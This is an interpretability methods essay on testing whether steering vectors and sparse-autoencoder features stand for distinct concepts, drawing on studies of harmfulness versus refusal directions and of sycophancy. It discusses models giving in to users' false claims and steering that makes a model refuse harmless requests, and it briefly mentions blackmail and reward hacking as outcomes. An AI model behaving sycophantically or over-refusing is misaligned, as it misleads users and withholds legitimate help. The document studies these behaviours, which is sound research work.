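A task can distinguish fear from anger only if the two emotions lead to different results on it. If both make a character in a story leave the room, and a steered model writes more departures, we can't tell which emotion the steering increased. Blackmail and reward hacking, which researchers have used as outcomes for emotion vectors, can have the same problem.

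A behavioural test needs an outcome that should differ between the two concepts. It also needs a judge that can tell the concepts apart, whether a person, a classifier or another language model. The test data must not have been used to make the features.

### An outcome that separates harmfulness from refusal

Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests, so harmfulness and refusal usually occur together. Earlier work found a direction that controls refusal, and researchers often assumed that it also represents harmfulness. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) tested this assumption in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

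Chat software wraps each request in a template, which adds a few fixed tokens after the user's last word. When Zhao and colleagues left these tokens out, Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 96% to 59%, which suggested that refusal is determined only after the request has ended. They therefore used activations at the last token of the request to make a "harmfulness" vector, and those at the last token of the template to make a "refusal" vector. Both vectors came mainly from harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it accepted. Harm and refusal always occur together in such examples, so only the token position could separate them.

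The informative requests are the harmful ones that the model accepts and the harmless ones that it refuses, such as "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?" Zhao and colleagues compared the activations for these requests with the average for refused harmful requests and the average for accepted harmless ones. At the end of the request, the activations were mostly closer to the average for requests of the same harmfulness. At the end of the template, they were closer to the average for requests that the model had handled the same way, though in Llama 2 only in later layers.

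Steering on ordinary requests couldn't confirm that the harmfulness and refusal vectors stand for different concepts. Adding either vector made Llama 3 refuse harmless requests, up to 94% of them with the harmfulness vector and 100% with the refusal vector. A model may refuse because it takes a request to be harmful or because something pushes it towards refusing, and the refusal rate alone can't distinguish these causes.

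Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question after each request, asking the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. Recognising harm should then lead to "Certainly", and refusing should lead to "No". On harmless requests, adding the harmfulness vector changed many answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal vector mostly left them at "No". On harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness vector changed answers to "No", but subtracting the refusal vector didn't. The average cosine similarity between the two vectors was only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

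The word "No" is a weakness of this test, because it is also a typical way to refuse. The refusal vector might make a request look slightly more harmful and at the same time favour the word "No" so strongly that the first effect doesn't show. In all the versions of the question that Zhao and colleagues list, "Certainly" means harmful. A researcher could add a version that asks whether the request is safe, so that "No" means harmful. If steering changes the share of "No" answers by $x_1$ in the original version and by $x_2$ in the new one, and the two effects add up, then

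$$\text{effect on the word} = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2}, \qquad \text{effect on judged harm} = \frac{x_2 - x_1}{2}$$

Zhao and colleagues also added the harmfulness vector only to tokens before the question, but added the refusal vector to all tokens because it had almost no effect on the earlier ones alone. This difference could explain some of the contrast. They describe their work as an existence proof that harmfulness is separable from refusal. The results support that claim better than any claim about how cleanly the two separate.

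### How a judge creates or hides cross-effects

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user too much. A judge of sycophancy can easily confuse deference in tone with deference in substance. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, asked models a factual question and then questioned their correct answers. One model, steered against sycophancy, replied, "You are absolutely correct to question me! My apologies," and then repeated its correct answer. The judge graded only factual accuracy, so it counted the reply as holding firm, whereas a judge that looks for apologies would have counted it as giving in.

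Such confusion can create a cross-effect that doesn't exist. Suppose a researcher steers with a praise vector, which raises the share of responses with praise from 10% to 90%. The share that agree with the user stays at 20%, whether or not a response contains praise. The judge recognises 90% of agreeing responses. It also mistakes disagreement for agreement in 5% of responses without praise and 35% of responses with it. The measured rates of agreement are

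$$\text{before: } 0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8\,(0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.35) = 24\%$$

$$\text{after: } 0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8\,(0.1 \times 0.05 + 0.9 \times 0.35) = 44\%$$

The praise vector appears to raise agreement by 19 percentage points (before rounding) although it has no effect on agreement at all.

A different mistake by the judge can hide a real cross-effect. Suppose the judge never labels a response as agreeing when it isn't, but detects 90% of agreeing responses that contain no praise and only 60% of those that do. If the same vector raises true agreement by 10 points, from 20% to 30%, measured agreement rises by only 1.5 points, from 17.4% to 18.9%.

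To find such errors, people need to label some responses of all four kinds: with and without agreement, and with and without praise. These should include steered responses, on which the judge may make different mistakes. The researcher can then estimate the judge's hit rate $t$ and false alarm rate $f$ separately for responses with and without praise. Within each group, a measured rate $m$ corresponds to a true rate of

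$$\frac{m - f}{t - f}$$

In the first example, the judge finds agreement in 46% of the responses with praise, and the formula gives $(0.46 - 0.35)/(0.90 - 0.35) = 20\%$, the correct value. The correction multiplies the noise in $m$ by 1.8, so using a more accurate judge is better than correcting the measured rate afterwards.

A single accuracy figure doesn't reveal this kind of error. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compares sycophancy about facts with sycophancy about opinions, using GPT-5 as the judge. A person agreed with 88% of the judge's labels on 100 examples drawn from all the paper's datasets. That leaves about 12 disagreements across two models and two kinds of sycophancy, too few to tell whether the judge is worse at one kind. The same judging method was also used both to label the responses from which the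 steering vectors were built and to score the steering experiments. If the judge tends to mistake apologies for agreement, the vector will partly represent apologies, and the judge will then count the additional apologies as successful steering. Testing on new prompts doesn't remove this bias, but using a different kind of judge for the final measurement might.

### Sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise

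The most detailed test of whether sycophancy is one concept comes from Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. In one of their examples, a user says that 18 − 12 is 5 and asks what the model thinks. Whether a response counts as sycophantic depends on both the user's claim and the right answer:

| | Model's answer is correct | Model's answer is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
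| **Agrees with the user** | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
| **Disagrees with the user** | Correct disagreement | Incorrect disagreement |

A model that can't answer a question correctly may repeat a user's false claim even if it isn't sycophantic. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore kept only questions that passed a *knowledge filter*. Without a user's claim in the prompt, the model had to make the correct answer at least 2.7 times as probable as any other and give it in at least 80% of 50 samples.

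They used nine datasets, one with arithmetic and eight with factual statements about topics such as cities and Spanish words. They varied the truth of the user's claim and the presence of praise independently. The third behaviour, *sycophantic praise*, covers remarks such as "You are brilliant". They counted all strong praise as sycophantic, and their prompts presented the user as a maths professor, for whom a subtraction is too easy to merit such praise. For each behaviour, they computed a difference-in-means vector from activations at the end of the response.

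In the arithmetic data, with the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the vectors for sycophantic and genuine agreement had AUCs of about 0.6 to 0.8 in layers 5 to 15. A general agreement signal is enough to produce those values. If all four kinds of response in the grid are equally common, a perfect detector of agreement ranks sycophantic agreement above both kinds of disagreement and ties it with genuine agreement, which gives an AUC of $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.5 = 0.83$. In layers 20 to 30, the AUCs rose above 0.97, which requires a distinction between the two kinds of agreement. Confusion matrices for Llama 3.3 70B show the same change across layers. A classifier in the early layers almost never mistook agreement for disagreement, but it picked the right kind of agreement only 53% of the time. In the late layers, it was right 93% of the time.

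The behaviours' directions also separated. For each behaviour, Vennemeyer and colleagues found the main direction shared by its vectors across the nine datasets. The directions for the two kinds of agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10 and 0.07 by layer 25, then became moderately similar again from layer 30. The praise direction had a cosine below 0.2 with both at every layer, and praise was already readable by layer 8. Four other models showed the same pattern.

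They then steered three models with each vector, one layer at a time. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, in the intended behaviour (the main effect) and in whichever of the other two behaviours changed more (the largest cross-effect). The last column gives the share of layers at which the main effect was at least 3 points and at least three times the largest cross-effect, with cross-effects below 1 point counted as 1.

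| Model | Vector | Main effect | Largest cross-effect | Selective layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 | 54% |
| | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 | 31% |
| | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 | 25% |
| | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 | 17% |
| | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 | 41% |
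| | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 | 28% |
| | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 | 63% |

Most cross-effects are small, but in Llama they reach 20% of the main effect for praise and 29% for genuine agreement. This measure is more lenient than the selectivity score of Mueller and colleagues, which divides by the sum of all cross-effects.

For the two kinds of agreement, however, the results can't show whether the vectors stand for distinct concepts, because a single vector for agreement in general would have given the same results. Because of the knowledge filter, the unsteered model agreed with nearly every true claim and almost no false ones, so Vennemeyer and colleagues steered towards sycophantic agreement and away from genuine agreement. Adding a general agreement vector would increase agreement with false claims, but agreement with true claims could hardly rise further. Subtracting it would reduce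 agreement with true claims, but agreement with false claims could hardly fall further. The cross-effects would look close to zero in both cases.

The separation of praise from agreement doesn't have this problem, since the praise vector could have raised sycophantic agreement and mostly didn't. The measure of praise is narrow, though. The model had to complete the phrase "you are" with an adjective, and a classifier labelled the result as negative, neutral or positive. The classifier was 97.9% accurate on 950 held-out examples, but a vector could make the model volunteer more praise in its answers without changing the adjective it gives in this test.

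Vennemeyer and colleagues also combined each behaviour's vectors from all nine datasets into a subspace, then removed that subspace from the activations by projection. Removing the subspace for sycophantic agreement reduced the AUC for that behaviour to between 0.44 and 0.55. Removing the subspace for praise did not affect that AUC, and removing the one for genuine agreement lowered it only in the early layers. Steering with each behaviour's vector also remained selective after they removed the subspaces of the other two behaviours.

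### The two external benchmarks

Vennemeyer and colleagues then applied the method to 2,451 questions from SycophancyEval, a benchmark that draws on common misconceptions. They used no knowledge filter here. Without steering, Qwen3-30B gave sycophantic agreement in 49.8% of responses and genuine agreement in 6.2%. The table shows how adding each vector changed these rates.

| Vector added | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement |
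|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | +2.9 points | +0.1 points |
| Genuine agreement | +0.9 points | +2.9 points |
| Praise | +0.2 points | 0.0 points |

This is better evidence against a single agreement feature than the controlled experiments are. Genuine agreement's own vector raised it by 2.9 points, so it had room to rise, but the vector for sycophantic agreement hardly moved it. The effects are small, however, even at eight times the steering strength of the main experiments. The study reports selectivity ratios of 4.5 for sycophantic agreement, 2.9 for genuine agreement and 14.3 for praise. The first two equal the largest main effect in points, because every cross-effect was below the 1-point minimum. They therefore reflect the size of the main effects more than how small the cross-effects were.

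The other benchmark, SYCON-Bench, has conversations in which a user keeps pressing a false belief over several turns. The vectors came from labelled responses to the benchmark. Adding the vector for sycophantic agreement made Qwen3-30B give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 turns for genuine agreement. But the number of times the model changed its position rose by 0.14 with the first vector and 0.10 with the second, so this measure barely distinguishes them. None of the reported outcomes measures genuine agreement, so they can't show whether the vector for sycophantic agreement leaves it unchanged.

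### Could agreement and truth explain the separation?

Sycophantic and genuine agreement differ in whether the user's claim is true. A model might therefore have one feature for agreeing and another for truth, with no feature specific to sycophancy. Suppose agreeing with the user adds a vector $g$ to the activation and giving a true answer adds a vector $t$, at right angles to $g$. The activations for the four kinds of response are then $g + t$ for genuine agreement, $g$ for sycophantic agreement, $t$ for correct disagreement and 0 for incorrect disagreement. If all four are equally common, subtracting the mean of the other three from each kind of agreement gives

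$$v_{\text{syc}} = g - \tfrac{1}{3}(g + 2t) = \tfrac{2}{3}(g - t), \qquad v_{\text{gen}} = (g + t) - \tfrac{1}{3}(g + t) = \tfrac{2}{3}(g + t)$$

and the cosine between them is

$$\cos(v_{\text{syc}}, v_{\text{gen}}) = \frac{|g|^2 - |t|^2}{|g|^2 + |t|^2}$$

A cosine of 0.99 means $t$ is 7% as long as $g$, and a cosine of 0.07 means it is 93% as long. A truth signal that grows between layers 10 and 25 would therefore produce the published geometry. If it then shrank relative to the agreement signal, the two directions would become more similar again, as they did from layer 30.

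Selective steering also fits this explanation. Adding $g - t$ pushes the model towards agreeing and away from the truth. Both effects favour repeating a user's false claim, but they oppose each other when the claim is true and can cancel. The results of removing the subspace for genuine agreement fit too, at least for a single pair of vectors. If $g$ and $t$ are equally long, $g - t$ is at right angles to $g + t$, so removing one leaves the other intact. In the early layers, where $t$ is short, removing one removes most of the other.

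The removal result is harder to explain this way because the study used nine datasets. If the relative length of $g$ and $t$ differed between datasets, the nine vectors for genuine agreement would together span both directions, and removing that subspace would also erase sycophantic agreement. But sycophantic agreement stayed detectable in the later layers. This is the study's best evidence for something beyond agreement and truth, though it is weak evidence if the ratio of $g$ to $t$ was nearly the same in every dataset.

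Vennemeyer and colleagues didn't test a separate truth direction, and they leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty. Their data could already provide one test. With $m$ for the mean activation of each kind of response, the researcher compares

$$m_{\text{genuine agreement}} - m_{\text{sycophantic agreement}} \quad\text{with}\quad m_{\text{correct disagreement}} - m_{\text{incorrect disagreement}}$$

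If the model represents only agreement and truth, both differences equal $t$. If it also represents sycophancy as a separate concept, the two differences should be further apart than estimates of the same difference from two halves of the data. We can't test this with the published confusion matrices, because they pool the two kinds of disagreement.

A behavioural experiment would be more decisive. The researcher adds the vector for sycophantic agreement and includes questions on which the user has made no claim:

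| User's claim | Prediction of agreement plus truth | Prediction of a feature specific to sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| False | More agreement | More agreement |
| True | Little change, because the two parts cancel | Little change |
| None | More wrong answers | Little change |

Only the last row separates the explanations. A random vector of the same length would control for damage from steering.

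Genadi and colleagues steered Gemma-3-4B with a truth direction from earlier work and with their own sycophancy direction. The truth direction improved accuracy both before and after the user's challenge, but it hardly changed how often the model abandoned a correct answer. The sycophancy direction reduced those reversals with little effect on accuracy. The average cosine between the two directions was −0.22. If sycophancy were an equal mixture of agreement and untruth, $g - t$, its cosine with $t$ would be −0.71, although noise in the probes would bring the measured value closer to zero. Sycophancy in this model is therefore probably more than the reverse of truth. But the study compares giving in only with holding firm, not with agreeing with a user who is right, so both kinds of agreement could still share one feature.

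In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads involved in sycophancy, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. Attention heads are the components that move information between token positions. In their multiple-choice questions, a user's wrong opinion might change the model's answer from D to B. For comparison, they swapped the labels so that B became the correct choice. The answer changes from D to B in both cases, but only the first change involves an opinion.

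They then replaced each head's output with its output on the original question. Heads from layer 17 onwards had similar effects in both cases (correlation 0.85), which suggests that they retrieve whichever answer the model gives. For earlier heads, the correlation was only 0.26, and some of them mattered mainly when the user had stated an opinion. Ablating a few of the latter removed most of the sycophantic agreement and left accuracy on plain questions largely intact.

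The model can thus lose information about the user's opinion while keeping information about the answer. This is consistent with the heads carrying a general signal for what the user believes, which would also contribute to genuine agreement. However, Chen and colleagues tested only wrong opinions. To test whether the heads contribute to both kinds of agreement, one could use questions that the model answers incorrectly on its own but correctly when the user suggests the right answer. If ablating the same heads removes this improvement, sycophantic and genuine agreement depend on a shared mechanism, even if their vectors at layer 25 are nearly orthogonal.

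Sycophantic agreement may also divide into types according to how the user prompts it. When Chen and colleagues changed how the user stated an opinion, such as by describing the answer instead of naming it, 8 of the 10 most influential early heads stayed the same. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", only 4 of the 10 did. Some of the other heads carried the original correct answer, possibly to suppress it.

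### Transfer steering: facts and opinions

*Transfer steering* tests whether two features are interchangeable. The researcher makes a vector from examples of concept A, steers with it on prompts for concept B, and compares the effect with that of B's own vector. If A and B are the same concept, A's vector should work about as well as B's. Poor transfer suggests that the concepts differ, provided that A's vector works on prompts for A.

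Baez and colleagues used this test on two kinds of sycophancy. In *factual sycophancy*, the model first corrects a false claim and then accepts it when the user objects. In *opinion sycophancy*, it first takes a neutral position and then adopts the user's opinion. They generated 3,000 conversations of each kind, drawing the objections for both from the same list of ten phrases. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote the final responses, and the researchers used these to make separate vectors for each model. The table shows by how many percentage points each vector could change the rate of each kind of sycophancy.

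| Vector | Gemma: factual | Gemma: opinion | Llama: factual | Llama: opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 68 | 82 | 22 | 19 |
| Opinion | 64 | 80 | 11 | 59 |

In Gemma, the choice of vector hardly matters. The two vectors have a cosine of 0.84, and the ratio introduced for steering matrices, which is 1 for a single feature, is $\sqrt{82 \times 64/(68 \times 80)} = 0.98$. In Llama, the cosine is −0.11 and, assuming the borrowed vectors moved the rates in the intended direction, the ratio is $\sqrt{19 \times 11/(22 \times 59)} = 0.40$.

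The Llama result shows a dissociation in only one direction. The opinion vector moved opinion sycophancy about five times as much as factual sycophancy, but the factual vector moved both about equally. The factual vector also had only a weak effect on factual sycophancy, and Baez and colleagues suggest that it may partly reflect irrelevant features of the data. A bad factual vector would produce a low cosine and poor transfer even if the model had one representation for both kinds of sycophancy. Split-half cosines could reveal noise in the vector, but they would not reveal a confound.

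Probes gave similar results when Baez and colleagues trained them on one kind of sycophancy and tested them on the other. In Gemma, a probe trained on factual sycophancy detected opinion sycophancy with an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.93 for a probe trained on opinion sycophancy. In Llama, the AUCs were 0.61 and 0.92. But a different probe could tell factual from opinion sycophancy almost perfectly in both models, with AUCs of 1.00. It could tell factual from opinion responses equally well when they weren't sycophantic, so it had probably learned whether the conversation was about a fact or an opinion. A probe can therefore separate two behaviours almost perfectly even when their vectors are practically interchangeable.

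Gemma's vectors could transfer well between facts and opinions because they represent stock phrases rather than sycophancy itself. A classifier given only the words of Gemma's responses detected factual sycophancy with an AUC of 0.97 and opinion sycophancy with an AUC of 0.91. Gemma's sycophantic replies often begin with a phrase such as "You are absolutely right to challenge me!", which suits both facts and opinions, so a vector for that phrase would transfer between them. Sycophancy was harder to detect from the words of Llama's responses, with AUCs of 0.88 and 0.84. To test this explanation, the researcher could remove the stock phrases, make the vectors again and have a judge score only the model's final position.

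Two models may represent sycophancy with different features because they were trained separately. If training rewards one model for giving a standard apology after any objection, a single feature would be enough, while another model might learn to handle facts and opinions separately. A claim that two features are distinct therefore applies only to the model tested, and the researcher has to repeat the test before extending the claim to other models.

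But the responses and the steering layer also differed between the models. Each model wrote its own responses, and Gemma gave in on 74% of the factual conversations and 26% of those about opinions, compared with 34% and 44% for Llama. The researchers steered Gemma at layer 18 and Llama at layer 10. In Qwen3-30B, the cosine between sycophantic and genuine agreement fell from 0.99 to 0.07 within about 15 layers, so when each model is tested at only one layer, an apparent difference between models could be due to depth. Giving both models the same written responses and comparing the vectors at every layer would rule out these two explanations.

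Distinguishing factual from opinion sycophancy was somewhat useful in Llama. With a single vector for both, Baez and colleagues could reduce factual sycophancy to 11% and opinion sycophancy to 14% at best without getting too many unusable responses. With two vectors whose strengths they set separately, they reached 9% and 7%. Part of this improvement may be luck, because two adjustable strengths give more settings to choose from than one.

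## Controls, statistics and the limits of what the tests identify

Luck can affect more than the choice of steering strengths. The edit itself can also mislead, because almost any push on the activations changes the text somewhat. A researcher who finds that the "afraid" vector raises fear but not anger should therefore repeat the experiment with vectors, SAEs and models that can't contain the proposed concept. Each control keeps part of the original procedure:

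| Control | What stays the same | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Edit with strength zero | The editing software | The software changes the output by itself |
| Random direction of equal length | The size of the push | Any push of this size has the effect |
| Vector from shuffled labels, rescaled to equal length | The stories and the averaging | Any difference among these stories has the effect |
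| Vector for an unrelated concept, such as formality | A concept that the model can express | Any meaningful vector has the effect |
| SAE with random parts | The number of latents and the search through them | Searching enough latents produces the effect |
| SAE trained on a randomly initialised model | The texts, the architecture and the labelling | The words in the texts produce the effect |

A random direction is the easiest control to beat, because most of its length lies along directions in which activations hardly vary. A vector computed from shuffled labels lies mostly along directions in which the stories' activations do vary, so it is a stricter control. The researcher should shuffle labels within each topic and use many control vectors. If $k$ of $n$ control vectors have at least as large an effect as the real one, the p-value is $(k+1)/(n+1)$. The smallest possible p-value is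 therefore 0.05 with 19 control vectors and 0.01 with 99.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how well an SAE scores when training can't adjust some of its parts. They first used artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. When all directions were equally common, three of four SAE designs reconstructed about 67% of the variance, but one of the three, BatchTopK, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine above 0.8. The fourth design, Top-K, recovered 99.9% of them. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real models, Top-K recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones.

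They then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with either the latents' directions or the encoder fixed at random values. In a milder version, they let the directions change but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or higher. The table shows average scores for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12. Random guessing would give a probe score of 0.5.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probe on one latent | Probe on five latents | RAVEL |
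|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Automatic labels also fitted the latents with near-random directions almost as well as they fitted the trained ones (0.88 against 0.90). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs on the standard tests, but no single baseline matches the trained SAEs on every test. The fixed directions come closest on the probe score, and the near-random ones come closest on RAVEL.

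"Near random" is also a loose description. If a vector has a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point, the component perpendicular to that starting point is 0.6 times the vector's length, and training can point this component at any concept. Two random directions in this model typically have a cosine of only 0.02. When the directions really were random, the RAVEL score fell to 0.55.

Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, trained SAEs scored significantly higher than the baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons on the one-latent probe and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. But at the later Gemma layer and in Llama, trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on RAVEL, where an edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5. The baselines' similar scores there are therefore uninformative.

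One objection is that an SAE may represent a concept with a group of latents, so single latents are the wrong thing to test. Korznikov and colleagues reply that researchers do label and steer single latents, and that the best baselines trailed by only 3% to 8% on five-latent probes, though five latents is still a small group. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than a verdict against SAEs, and the results support that narrower conclusion.

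The researcher can repeat the whole search for fear and anger latents in an SAE with random directions. If the best "afraid" and "angry" latents there look as distinct as those in the trained SAE, the result may come from choosing among 73,728 latents.

### SAEs trained on untrained models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. Another language model labelled 100 latents from each SAE, then used the labels to judge which highlighted tokens had activated each latent.

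The scores for trained and random weights overlapped in the largest model, but random weights scored lower in the smallest. Scores fell to near chance only in another control, which gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector, so even the same word had no consistent representation.

A random network can preserve structure that was already in the text. Suppose the input is a sum of a few word directions, $x = Dz$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

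$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions change, but the same few entries of $z$ are active, so an SAE may still find a latent for "afraid" in a network that has learned nothing about fear. Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, and Heap and colleagues leave open whether this preserved sparsity explains their results.

In the trained models, the number of different tokens that activated a latent grew in later layers, while in the random models most latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues therefore don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum discussion of the result, a commenter relays replies from other interpretability researchers who accept the result but attribute part of it to the labelling method. Earlier work on chess models also found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful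 structure from trained networks than from random ones.

A researcher comparing "afraid" and "angry" should run the same comparison on a randomised copy of the model. If the copy separates the emotions equally well, vocabulary is enough to explain the separation, as it was for much of what Barenholtz found with static word embeddings.

### "Not significant" does not mean "no effect"

Suppose a judge finds anger in 5 of 100 texts without steering and in 7 of 100 texts written with the "afraid" vector. The difference is 2 percentage points, and its standard error is

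$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{100} + \frac{0.07 \times 0.93}{100}} = 0.034$$

The 95% confidence interval for the cross-effect runs from about −4.6 to +8.6 points. It includes zero, so the effect isn't significant, but it also includes an 8-point increase, which would more than double the rate of angry texts. If a nonsignificant effect counted as evidence that the concepts are distinct, a researcher could get that evidence by collecting less data.

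The earlier rule avoids this by requiring the whole 90% interval to lie within a margin $\pm\delta$ fixed in advance. It amounts to an *equivalence test*, which starts from the opposite assumption, that the cross-effect is too large. To reject that assumption, two one-sided tests at the 5% level must both succeed, one ruling out a true difference of $+\delta$ or more and the other ruling out $-\delta$ or less.

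The 90% interval runs from −3.5 to +7.5 points. With a margin of 5 points the result is inconclusive, but with a margin of 8 the features would pass.

If anger appears in about 6% of texts, an 80% chance of passing at a margin of 5 percentage points requires about 390 texts per condition when the true difference is zero, and about 770 when it is 2 points. With 2,000 texts per condition and the same rates of 5% and 7%, the 95% interval for the difference would run from 0.5 to 3.5 points, so the cross-effect would be statistically significant but still small enough to pass.

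Using the same prompts with and without steering usually makes the estimated difference more precise. If steering made 4 of the 100 texts angry and 2 stop being angry, the standard error of the difference falls from 3.4 to 2.4 percentage points, and the 90% interval narrows to −2.0 to +6.0.

The comparison of SAEs has the same problem. In the one-latent probe test, trained SAEs scored 0.029 higher than those with fixed random directions, and the difference wasn't significant. But each average came from three training runs, which are too few to establish that the two kinds of SAE score equally well. A 90% interval for the difference, based on the published standard deviations, runs from about −0.01 to 0.07, and 0.07 is nearly a third of the trained SAEs' advantage over guessing.

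### From one pair to thousands

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of concepts. Sofroniew and colleagues' 171 emotions make

$$\frac{171 \times 170}{2} = 14{,}535$$

pairs, with two cross-effects each. The amount of text grows more slowly, because the researcher can rate every text for every emotion. With 100 texts per vector, 17,100 steered texts fill the whole matrix.

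If none of these pairs had a cross-effect and the researcher tested each pair for one at the 5% level, about 727 tests would still look significant. The *Bonferroni correction* divides 5% by the number of tests. Here, that would require about four times as much text per condition for the same chance of detecting a real effect. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict and limits the *false discovery rate*, the average share of false findings among those reported. The researcher sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $0.05\,k/m$, and reports the results with the $k$ smallest p-values.

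Equivalence tests also need a correction for multiple comparisons if the researcher searches all pairs and reports the ones that pass. A claim that *all* the emotions are distinct needs no correction, because every pair must pass, but this requirement also makes the claim hard to establish. If each pair has an 80% chance of passing and the tests are independent, three pairs will all pass 51% of the time, and the 45 pairs among ten emotions will almost never all pass.

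The problem is larger for SAEs because they have so many latents. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) considers 32,000 latents, of which about 1,600 would pass a 5% test by chance. It uses *knockoffs*, artificial copies of the latents that keep their correlations with one another but add no information about the task. A latent counts as a discovery only if it scores higher than its copy by a margin that the copies rarely achieve. About 25% of the highly active latents in one layer passed, and the paper calls the other 75% noise or spurious correlations. That conclusion makes the same mistake as the 5-and-7 example, because a real latent can also fail when there is too little data.

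### Tests that allow early stopping

Researchers often generate 100 texts, then generate more if the result is unclear. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) points out that ordinary p-values and confidence intervals lose their guarantees when people do this. For example, checking a 5% test at five evenly spaced points raises the chance of a false alarm to about 14%.

An *e-process* avoids this. It is a running score that starts at 1, never goes negative and, if the hypothesis under test is true, has an average of at most 1 whenever the researcher stops. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. To test whether ablating a latent lowers performance, the researcher could use

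$$E_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 + 0.5\,x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is $+1$ if ablation lowers the score on prompt $i$ and $-1$ if it raises it. If both are equally likely, each factor averages 1. Eight drops in a row give $1.5^8 = 25.6$, and the researcher can stop there.

Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* builds e-processes from paired runs with and without ablation. It tests many latents using *e-BH*, a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. This procedure sorts $K$ latents from highest to lowest e-value and reports the top $k$, where $k$ is the largest number for which the $k$-th e-value is at least $K/(0.05\,k)$. It limits the false discovery rate no matter how the tests depend on one another (*Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection*, 2026), which is useful for a steering matrix because all comparisons share the same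 unsteered texts.

Khera tested 89 latents of GPT-2 Small on a task where the model must identify which of two people receives something. Six passed, each with an e-value of at least 297, while the knockoff method selected none. Five of the six have published interpretations that fit the task. The e-value method made no false discoveries in ten runs on synthetic data with known answers.

These tests show that a latent matters for a task, but not that it is distinct from another latent, and they leave the other 83 latents undecided. The same approach can also test distinctness. If $y_i$ is the change in anger on prompt $i$, measured from −1 to 1, the factor $1 + 0.5\,(\delta - y_i)$ averages at most 1 when the true cross-effect is $\delta$ or more. The test multiplies these factors across prompts, and a second running product does the same for cross-effects of $-\delta$ or less. The features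 pass when both products have reached 20, which takes 32 prompts if $\delta = 0.2$ and anger doesn't change on any prompt.

### Why outputs can't single out one vector

Better statistics can't remove a further limit, which Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, state as a proof:

1. A small push $\alpha v$ changes the model's output scores by about $\alpha J v$, where the matrix $J$ contains the rate at which each score changes with each entry of the activation.
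2. Suppose the later layers ignore some direction $v_0$, so that $J v_0 = 0$.
3. Then $J(v + \beta v_0) = Jv$ for every number $\beta$.
4. Infinitely many vectors therefore have the same effect as $v$, and no test of the outputs can show which of them the model itself uses.

For example, if the activation has three entries and later layers use only the first two, then the vectors $(1, 0, 5)$ and $(1, 0, -5)$ have identical effects despite a cosine of −0.92.

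The proof depends on step 2. $J$ has one row per vocabulary token, far more rows than an activation has entries, so it need not map any direction exactly to zero. The proof also requires the same direction to map to zero on every prompt. In practice, though, a direction with effects too small to measure causes the same problem.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested five traits, including formality and politeness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They made a vector for each trait, added a random vector at right angles to it, and compared the trait's ratings on 100 new prompts with and without the random vector. They measured differences with Cohen's $d$, the difference in means divided by the standard deviation, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. The average $d$ was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. Noise alone would give about 0.11 for two independent sets of 100 ratings, so the random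 vector had little visible effect on the traits.

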